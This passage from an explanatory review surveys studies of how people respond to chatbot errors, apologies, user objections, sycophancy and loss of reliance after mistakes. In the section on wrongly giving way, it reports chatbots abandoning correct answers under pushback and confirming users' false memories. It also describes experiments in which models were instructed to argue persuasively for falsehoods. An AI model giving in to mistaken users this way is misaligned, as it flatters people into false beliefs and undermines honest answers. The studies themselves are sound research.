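If a regression has no constant term, some programs divide by the sum of squared distances from zero instead. The published F statistic of 34.22 matches a regression of that kind with 33 people. Their average fall in belief was 2.79 points with a standard deviation of 1.63, which makes the squared distances add up to about 342 from zero but only 85 from the average. An R² of 0.825 then implies squared errors of about 60:

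- measured from zero, 1 − 60/342 ≈ 0.825;
- measured from the average, 1 − 60/85 ≈ 0.3.

Nearly everyone's belief fell, so a prediction of zero change is easy to beat. Predicting a fall of 2.79 points for every person, without using any information about them, would score 0.75 on the first measure. The four ratings therefore explain about 30% of the variation, which is consistent with a correlation of 0.382. Part of that 30% is chance, because four ratings fitted to only 33 people would explain some of the variation even if they were unrelated to the change in belief.

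The evidence for the bond has two other weaknesses. The correlation in Drew's group was significantly higher than in Dr. Kerry's (p = 0.045), but by the same test it was not significantly higher than in the web-page group (p of about 0.09). Participants also rated their bond with Drew after the correction, so the correlation may have arisen because people who found Drew's explanation convincing then felt closer to Drew.

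### Apologies and feelings

Chatbots usually apologise when a user points out a mistake. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, asked which kind of apology people prefer. They drew on the philosopher Nick Smith, who lists twelve features of a full apology, including acknowledging the facts, accepting responsibility and committing to do better. From these they derived three styles:

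- a bare apology, which is just "I'm sorry";
- an explanatory apology, which adds how the error came about;
- an empathic apology, which adds what the error may have cost the user.

The 162 participants read conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot cited a nonexistent article about mindfulness at work. In another, it gave the wrong time for a restaurant booking because of a time-zone mix-up. In the third, it suggested nursing or teaching, and Alice asked whether it would have suggested the same to a boy. Participants saw two apologies at a time and chose the better one.

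People preferred the explanatory apology for the booking and the empathic one for the career advice, where some read the explanation as an excuse. The order for the invented reference was the same as for the booking, with the explanatory apology first and the bare one last, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. There may be a weak preference that the experiment was too small to detect.

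Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people lack a model for this situation, because a person who invents a source seldom admits it so readily. A simpler explanation may be that participants cared less about the apology than about the replacement article. In every version the chatbot then supplied a real article, and many participants who chose the bare apology did so because it was short.

Participants also rated their reactions to each error on a seven-point scale. The combined score for anger and unwillingness to use the chatbot again was 3.69 for the invented reference, 3.43 for the wrong booking time and 3.27 for the career advice. All three scores are below the middle of the scale, and the differences could be due to chance. But people expected to trust the chatbot's next answer less after the invented reference than after the wrong booking time. One participant said "there's a difference"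 between mixing up a time zone and making up an entire article.

Whether people get angry is therefore a poor guide to what they think of the chatbot. Another participant wouldn't be angry about the invented reference, because it was only one mistake, but probably wouldn't use the chatbot again. In Sen and Lee's experiment, by contrast, some people felt deceived. After Dr. Kerry corrected Drew, one participant concluded that Drew had been friendly to cover up a lie. In the self-correction group, Drew made the same mistake but admitted it, and others took the admission as a sign of honesty.

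The apology experiment can't show whether apologising restores trust, because every version included an apology and participants rated their trust after each type of error, not after each style of apology. Participants also had nothing at stake. Alice had already found that the reference didn't exist, so participants didn't have to check it themselves, a step many users never take, and they lost no time to the error.

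Alice's next reply is also a doubtful example. In the explanatory apology, the chatbot tells her that it writes from patterns in its training data without checking them. If so, she has the same reason to doubt the new reference as the old one. But in every version, she thanks the chatbot and says the new reference sounds right. A real user who did that could accept a second fake reference and think better of the chatbot.

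### How often users object

The researchers arranged the corrections in these experiments, but in ordinary use a correction often depends on the user objecting. The best evidence on how often users object comes from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations with people who received free access in return for sharing them.

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, used a language model to label 100,000 English conversations from 2023 and 2024. The model identified some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of the conversations with failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The user was plainly dissatisfied in 12%, and the other 9% were mixed.

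The 79% figure doesn't measure how many failures users missed. Many conversations ended after one question and answer, so users had no later message in which to complain. Among longer conversations, the share without an overt sign fell to 50%. Some users may have seen the error and left, which looks the same in a log as accepting it. "Failure" also covers much more than false claims, including answers that missed the point of the question.

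Potts and Sudhof put 2,000 of the questions to four newer models and found far fewer failures, most of them still without an overt sign such as a user complaint. Only the drop in failures is informative. Each conversation contained a single question and the original users never saw the new answers, so they had no chance to complain.

Whether users object seems to depend more on whether the chatbot disagrees with them than on whether it is right. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, selected WildChat conversations up to July 2025 in which the chatbot clearly challenged or endorsed a position the user had stated. A language model judged whether the chatbot's stance was correct. The table shows how often users who replied doubted, disputed or rejected that stance.

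| | Chatbot judged right | Chatbot judged wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot challenged the user | 19.3% | 23.8% | 20.5% |
| Chatbot endorsed the user's view | 7.2% | 12.2% | 8.2% |

Users objected more often to the chatbot's justified challenges than to its mistaken endorsements. For both challenges and endorsements, objections were only slightly more common when the chatbot was wrong than when it was right (d′ was about 0.15 for challenges and 0.30 for endorsements, counting objections to wrong stances as hits).

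These figures depend heavily on which challenges are labeled right or wrong. When a different model judged a sample of them, users objected to 14% of the challenges it judged right and 27% of those it judged wrong, which raises d′ to about 0.46. The conversations were also unusually clear cases. In a random sample of 50 challenges, users objected to only 8% to 10%. Users left slightly more often after a challenge than after an endorsement, perhaps because some disagreed but didn't think it worth arguing.

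In the challenges, the chatbot corrects a user by telling them that they are mistaken. About four in five users who replied did not dispute the correction, but they may not have changed their minds, since a user can ignore a correction and move on to the next question.

### What users say and what the chatbot does

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sort negative feedback into four kinds: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out that the answer is wrong, pointing out that it is wrong and explaining how to fix it, and asking for missing information. The scheme comes from *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024), which collected more than 170,000 pieces of feedback from chats.

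Under this broad definition, Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in the user's second message in 30 of 34 sampled WildChat conversations. Much of it has little to do with false claims. For example, a request to label a graph's axis counts because the first graph lacked the label. The definition therefore covers some omissions, which users evidently point out when they can see what is missing.

Objections can also express a preference. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. A model classified only 48% of the objections in their sample as ones that would apply to everyone who asked the same question.

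One study tested whether a user's objection helps a model improve its answer. Two models revised 1,000 answers from real conversations, once with the user's objection and once with only an instruction to improve the answer. Another model judged whether each revision dealt with the objection.

| Faults fixed | Without the objection | With the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Smaller model | 26% | 53% |

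The comparison suggests that it is worth objecting to a false answer, especially from a weaker model. The exact rates are less reliable, because the judge's agreement with human reviewers on a sample of these answers was only 0.24 after allowing for chance. Agreement was 0.81 in a companion test where the researchers planted the errors. In that test, the larger model fixed 86% of the errors without an objection and 96% with one.

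Logs of older models give a less favourable picture of the replies users got after objecting. Liu, Zhang and Choi used an automatic scorer to compare the chatbot's original answer with its next reply. The scorer rated the new reply better 58% of the time when the scorer took the objection into account and 25% of the time when it didn't. The 25% figure may understate the improvement, because a scorer can't give credit for fixing a fault it doesn't detect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at answers from real conversations that the larger model had fixed only with the help of an objection, and their judge rated the fixed version better in only 34% of cases.

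### When the chatbot wrongly gives way

These tests concern objections to faulty answers. When a user objects to a correct answer, the chatbot should keep it, but models often change it, which researchers call sycophancy. In one test in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Claude 4.5 correctly answered that Mars is known as the Red Planet, then switched to Venus when told that most people disagreed.

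*Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across several models, asking "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers. When the user asserted something false, models abandoned a correct judgement in 13% to 27.5% of cases. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, challenges that offered no new information turned right answers into wrong ones and did not correct wrong ones. A user who suspects an error therefore gains little from just expressing doubt. An objection that identifies the fault gives the model information it can use, though it will also mislead the model if the user is mistaken.

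Anthropic reports that in real conversations, too, Claude was sycophantic more often when people pushed back (18%) than when they didn't (9%). People pushed back most often in conversations about relationships (21%). Relationship advice seldom has a right answer that can be checked, so these figures can't show how often users got Claude to retract a true statement. People may also push back more in conversations where sycophancy is likely for other reasons, such as Claude hearing only one side of a quarrel.

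When a chatbot wrongly abandons a correct answer, it looks the same to the user as when it fixes a real error, because in both cases it apologizes and gives a new answer. If people trust a chatbot more for correcting itself, as the ratings of Drew suggest, they may also trust it more for giving in when they are wrong. The tests of models giving in used scripted objections, so they don't show what a user would have come to believe.

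In the simulated witness interviews described in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), a chatbot questioned people about a robbery and suggested that the robbers had arrived by car, although they had come on foot. When a participant accepted this, the chatbot confirmed the mistake, repeated it and elaborated on why it mattered. People interviewed in this way formed more false memories. The chatbot introduced this error, but its confirmation would look the same if a user had introduced it.

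Some users notice when a chatbot agrees too readily. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that about 8% of the discussions it examined were about custom instructions to prevent this, such as telling ChatGPT to look for gaps and biases in the user's views. Other users ignored the flattering parts of an answer or moved to another chatbot. Users have less reason to do any of this when they have just won an argument with a chatbot about a fact.

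## Whether people rely less on a chatbot after learning that it was wrong

A false answer is evidence about a chatbot's reliability, so it might make sense for a user who accepts that an answer was false to rely on the chatbot less, either for everything or only for similar questions. How much less depends on how often the chatbot is right, and a single error gives only a rough idea of that.

### Earlier research on algorithms

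Psychologists studied this question with simpler programs before chatbots were common. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves the usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Few drivers would stop trusting their own judgement after that, but many would lose confidence in a satnav that made the same mistake.

They tested this idea in five studies in which a statistical model made better forecasts than people did. In the first, 361 people played the part of a university admissions officer and forecast how well business students had done. Some made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results, some saw the model's forecasts and the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus. Across the studies, people who had seen the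 model's forecasts, and therefore its mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it do better than the human forecaster.

Other experiments found a preference for algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to estimate a person's weight from a photograph. Participants then read some advice, 163 pounds, and could revise their estimate. The advice was the average of 415 earlier guesses, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to other people or to an algorithm. They measured its influence as follows:

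weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first guesses 143 pounds, is advised that the answer is 163, and then moves to 153 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. On average, people gave advice a weight of 0.45 when it came from "an algorithm" and 0.30 when it came from other people.

These findings are compatible because nobody in the weight experiment had seen the algorithm make a mistake. Logg and colleagues point out that participants in the 2015 studies who had seen neither forecaster perform chose the model more often than the human, although later writers often cite those studies as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. Together, the experiments suggest that people start with a fairly high opinion of algorithms and lower it when they see errors.

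This pattern might not hold for chatbots. A chatbot gives reasons and answers objections, which could expose a weak answer or make it more convincing. Its user can also keep part of an answer and change the rest. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, a follow-up to the 2015 studies, suggests that this matters, because people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its output. Chatbot users also often never find out whether an answer was right, whereas participants who watched the statistical model saw the true results.

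### Advisers that were always, sometimes or never right

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested both of these differences in four experiments. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer after each conversation.

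In most cases the adviser was a language model, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, so the share of people who switched measures how much they still relied on it. People in the feedback groups saw the correct answer after each conversation.

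| Experiment | Correct answers shown? | Last question | Adviser always right before | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (123 students) | Yes | One they were unsure about | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 (128 students) | No | One they were unsure about | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 (106 students) | Yes | One they had confidently got right | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 (97 students) | No | One they had confidently got right | 38% | – | 48% |
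| 4 (140 adults) | Yes | One they were sure about | 90% | 55% | – |

People who got feedback followed an adviser less often if it had a bad record, but without feedback its record made no detectable difference. In the third experiment, 48% of people without feedback followed the adviser that had always been wrong and 38% followed the one that had always been right, but that gap could be due to chance. The first two experiments took place at different times, so their participants may have differed. The third avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to feedback or no feedback.

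Jones and colleagues accurately summarise the 67% and 21% as people learning to trust helpful models more than unhelpful ones. But in that experiment the adviser's last answer was always wrong and the participant's own answer was right, so two thirds of the people with a previously reliable adviser gave up a correct answer. On average, they had been about 95% confident in it.

A bad record also had less effect than one might expect. In the first experiment, 61% of participants followed an adviser after being shown that it had been wrong four times in a row. They were unsure of their own answers, but 61% is still well above the roughly 40% that the researchers estimate would have switched by chance.

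Feedback did not help people tell the adviser's right answers from its wrong ones. In the last conversation of the first experiment, where the adviser was right about half the time, people switched to its answer 76% of the time when it was right and 82% when it was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance. The share of correct answers to the question discussed went from 51% before the conversation to 47% after it. Feedback did change how readily people followed the adviser, much as a warning can move a reader's cutoff without improving d′.

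The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with other participants acting as advisers. Nobody told the decision-makers whether their adviser was human, but 94% of those who talked to GPT-5 recognised it as an AI. In the first conversation, before either adviser had a record, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it and human advisers persuaded 50%. In the last conversation, people followed GPT-5's advice 90% of the time if it had always been right and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which do not differ significantly.

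As in the older studies, mistakes reduced reliance on the machine more than on the human advisers. But people had followed the human advisers less from the start, so their reliance had less room to fall. Many of the human advisers also explained correct answers badly. Even the GPT-5 adviser that was wrong half the time persuaded about as many people as the human advisers who had always been right, so people were not abandoning machines for humans.

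Conversation made people more likely to follow advice. In the third experiment, some participants saw only a one-line message stating which answer was correct. It persuaded 17% of them, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. With feedback, a bad record reduced reliance on both kinds of advice, from 25% to 6% for the one-line message and from 67% to 21% for the conversation. Experiments that give only a recommendation may therefore understate how many people would follow the same advice from a chatbot.

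### Resisting a false claim without distrusting the adviser

People resisted some of the false claims. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, the adviser persuaded 81% of people who disagreed with it and received no feedback when it argued for the truth, and 48% when it argued for a falsehood. People whose adviser was always wrong therefore rejected about half of its attempts to talk them out of a correct answer, but in the last conversation they followed it at least as often as other people followed an adviser that had always been right.

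Jones and colleagues suggest that participants were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. Ratings from the second experiment partly support this. People thought the always-wrong adviser had made more mistakes than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often.

The choice of questions may also explain the result. Of the first four, the participant had confidently answered two correctly and two incorrectly. An adviser that was always right agreed with the participant on the first pair and disagreed on the second, while one that was always wrong did the reverse. Either adviser therefore agreed twice and disagreed twice, on questions the participant felt equally certain about. Without feedback, the participant could only have told the two kinds of adviser apart by their arguments.

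Outside the laboratory, people may find it easier to tell whether a chatbot is reliable. If most of the things they feel sure about are true, an unreliable chatbot will contradict them more often than a reliable one. The researchers deliberately balanced agreement and disagreement, and they acknowledge that this may have prevented people from learning. Their questions were also unusually deceptive, and 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

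Some false claims failed to persuade participants because the model conceded that they were false. Across the experiments, this happened in 8% of the conversations in which language models had to defend a falsehood. In one task, the model had to argue that a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-ten size on day five. The right answer is day nine, and the model conceded this more than half the time. A participant who kept the right answer after the model conceded may not have resisted a persuasive argument.

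The experiments have other limits. The researchers told the models which answers to support, and a chatbot may produce less skilful arguments for an accidental error. They also chose hard questions, on which a pilot group scored 47%, slightly worse than guessing. The first three experiments used students at one US university, who earned nothing extra for correct answers. The fourth used a wider group of adults but gave everyone feedback, so the finding that people learn nothing without feedback comes only from students. No adviser had a record of, say, nine right answers in ten, which would be closer to many people's experience of a chatbot.

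Participants also got better feedback than most users do, because it was immediate and came from a source they had no reason to doubt. When a chatbot corrects itself, users have only the chatbot's own claim that the new answer is right, and the admission of error may even raise their opinion of the chatbot.

### The number of errors and the difficulty of the task

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) used less extreme error rates in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five of the attempts failed, and the failures were on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

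Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, each worth $0.50 if the tool succeeded. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who bid at least that much paid the drawn price rather than their bid. Under this rule, people do best by bidding what they think the chance is worth. Someone who cares only about average winnings should bid $0.50 times their estimate of the tool's probability of success, so each bid implies an estimate.

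| Failures in ten attempts | Average bid | Probability of success implied by the bid | Success rate seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0.27 | 54% | 90% |
| Three | $0.24 | 48% | 70% |
| Five | $0.21 | 42% | 50% |

People relied only slightly less on a tool that failed more often. The average bid was $0.06 lower for the worst tool than for the best, while the difference in success rates alone would justify a gap of $0.20. This small reaction may have been reasonable. People had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams and may have doubted they could do it well. Ten attempts are also a small sample, so it is reasonable to combine them with earlier experience of AI.

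Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to reduce reliance more than failures on complex ones, because a tool that fails where a person would succeed seems unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after failures on simple diagrams and $0.25 after failures on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants' general expectations of AI did fall more after failures on simple diagrams, so opinions again changed more clearly than behaviour. In an exploratory analysis, people who seldom read or watched anything about AI bid less after five failures on simple diagrams than after five on complex ones.

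This tool was not a chatbot, and participants could not overlook its failures because the screen showed whether each attempt had succeeded and then summarised the results. They were therefore in much the same position as the people who received feedback in Jones and colleagues' experiments, whereas chatbot users see no label telling them that a reference is invented.

### Apparent mistakes without feedback

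Even without feedback, an error that is obvious to the user might reduce reliance. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 377 US residents who looked at 160 photographs of faces. For each face, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, read an AI's prediction ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could then revise their estimate. They never learned anyone's true age.

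The researchers found 3,122 cases in which the AI probably seemed obviously wrong to the participant. In these cases, the participant was at least 90% sure, the AI disagreed, and the participant changed their estimate by no more than five percentage points. The researchers counted only participants who had changed at least one earlier estimate, to exclude people who had ignored the AI from the start.

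In the raw data, people revised their estimate for the next face 10.7% of the time after an apparent mistake by the AI and 22.0% of the time otherwise. People who seldom change their minds produced many of the cases with an apparent mistake, so this gap does not by itself show a loss of trust. When the researchers compared participants with their own usual behaviour and allowed for the round and the current face, the gap shrank from 11.3 percentage points to 0.7, which could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The average size of the revisions did not clearly fall either, but average movement towards the AI's verdict fell by 0.7 points on a 100-point scale (p = 0.02).

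An apparent mistake therefore had at most a small effect on the next judgement. The AI may also have been right and the participant wrong in many of these cases, because the researchers selected them by what the participant believed, not by the person's actual age.

Telling people how accurate the AI was didn't change much either. The half of participants who were told it was right about 76% of the time revised their estimates in much the same way as the others. When asked afterwards how accurate the AI had been, they answered 68% on average, compared with 67% among people who hadn't been told its accuracy.

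### What users say they did

In everyday use, people can also stop using a chatbot or use it for different things. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and US who had received false or misleading answers. Afterwards, 54.1% continued to use ChatGPT as before, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

These figures probably understate how many people give up. The survey included only people who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months, which excluded anyone who had stopped before then. It also covered more than false claims. The most common complaint was oversimplified answers, reported by 54% of participants, followed by factual errors at 40% and made-up stories at 16%. Someone who carried on after an oversimplified answer might have reacted differently to an invented reference.

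The researchers also interviewed 12 of the participants in early 2024. Eight had cut back on using ChatGPT for the kind of task where it had failed, including one who had gone back to Google. Three others carried on as before, saying they used it for simple tasks where errors were easy to spot. Only four of the 12 described losing trust. Two of those who cut back said their trust had grown overall as they discovered what ChatGPT was good at. A survey question about trust in general would not have shown that people were cutting back on particular kinds of task.

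Total use is a poor measure of how people react to errors. Jones and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and about two thirds of the chatbot users Ryser and colleagues surveyed believed they had encountered a hallucination. Finding an error evidently doesn't drive most people away. But the total includes new users, and it doesn't show whether experienced users have started to check answers or have moved to less risky tasks.

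### When relying less is the right response

Whether people should rely less on a chatbot after an error depends on how accurate it is compared with the alternative, which is often the user's own judgement. The photograph experiment makes this comparison possible because the researchers knew everyone's true age. The AI was right 76.3% of the time, participants' first estimates were on the right side of 50% for 61.8% of the faces, and the two agreed 62.5% of the time. For every 1,000 faces, these rates imply roughly the following numbers:

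| | Participant right | Participant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 503 | 260 | 763 |
| AI wrong | 115 | 122 | 237 |
| Total | 618 | 382 | 1,000 |

The AI and the participant disagreed about 375 faces, and the AI was right about 260 of them, or 69%. Both were right about another 503 faces, which add equally to their totals, so the AI's advantage when they disagreed (260 − 115) equals its advantage overall (763 − 618). Someone who has no other information and can't check should therefore side with the AI whenever it is more accurate than they are on that kind of question, even though it will sometimes be wrong.

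By this standard, participants relied on the AI too little. Following it every time would have raised their accuracy from 62% to 76%, but they reached only 66%. Anyone who relied on it even less after an apparent mistake would probably have made more errors.

Most users don't know a chatbot's accuracy and have to estimate it from the answers they have checked. One simple estimate is the rule of succession, which treats every possible accuracy as equally likely beforehand:

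estimated accuracy = (right answers + 1) / (answers checked + 2)

In Jones and colleagues' experiments with feedback, this gives an accuracy of 5/6 for an adviser that had been right four times out of four, 1/2 for one that had been right twice and 1/6 for one that had never been right. The feedback also showed participants that they had been wrong about two of the four questions they felt sure of, which puts their own accuracy at 1/2. It was therefore reasonable for people in the third experiment to follow a reliable adviser, even though some of them gave up a correct answer by doing so. It was much less reasonable to follow an adviser that had been wrong every time, as 61% did in the first experiment.

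Without feedback, participants could judge the adviser only by their general experience of chatbots. Trusting it was reasonable in that position, because the models could have answered the questions correctly if the researchers hadn't told them to argue for the wrong answer.

Under this rule, the same error should also matter more to some users than to others. A user who has checked 40 answers and found 38 correct would estimate the chatbot's accuracy at 93%, and one more error would lower that only to 91%. If the first answer a user checks is wrong, the estimate falls from 50% to 33%. Answers that the user accepted without checking don't count towards the total.

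The checked answers should also come from the same kind of task as the next question. An invented reference is much better evidence about a chatbot's other references than about its ability to correct spelling. Most of the interviewed ChatGPT users roughly followed this principle, cutting back only on the kind of task that had gone wrong. The checked answers should also come from the same model. One interviewee's complaint that ChatGPT knew nothing after 2021 is a poor guide to a current chatbot that can search the web.

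If a user has no answer of their own and the alternative is to do nothing until they can check, they should act without checking only when the chatbot's accuracy is above Kalai and colleagues' threshold for guessing, L/(1 + L). Here L is the loss from acting on a wrong answer divided by the gain from acting on a right one. For someone choosing a film, L might be 1 and the threshold 50%, so a fall in estimated accuracy from 93% to 91% doesn't change what they should do. For someone working out a drug dose, L might be 99 and the threshold 99%, so they should have been checking the answers before the error as well as after it.
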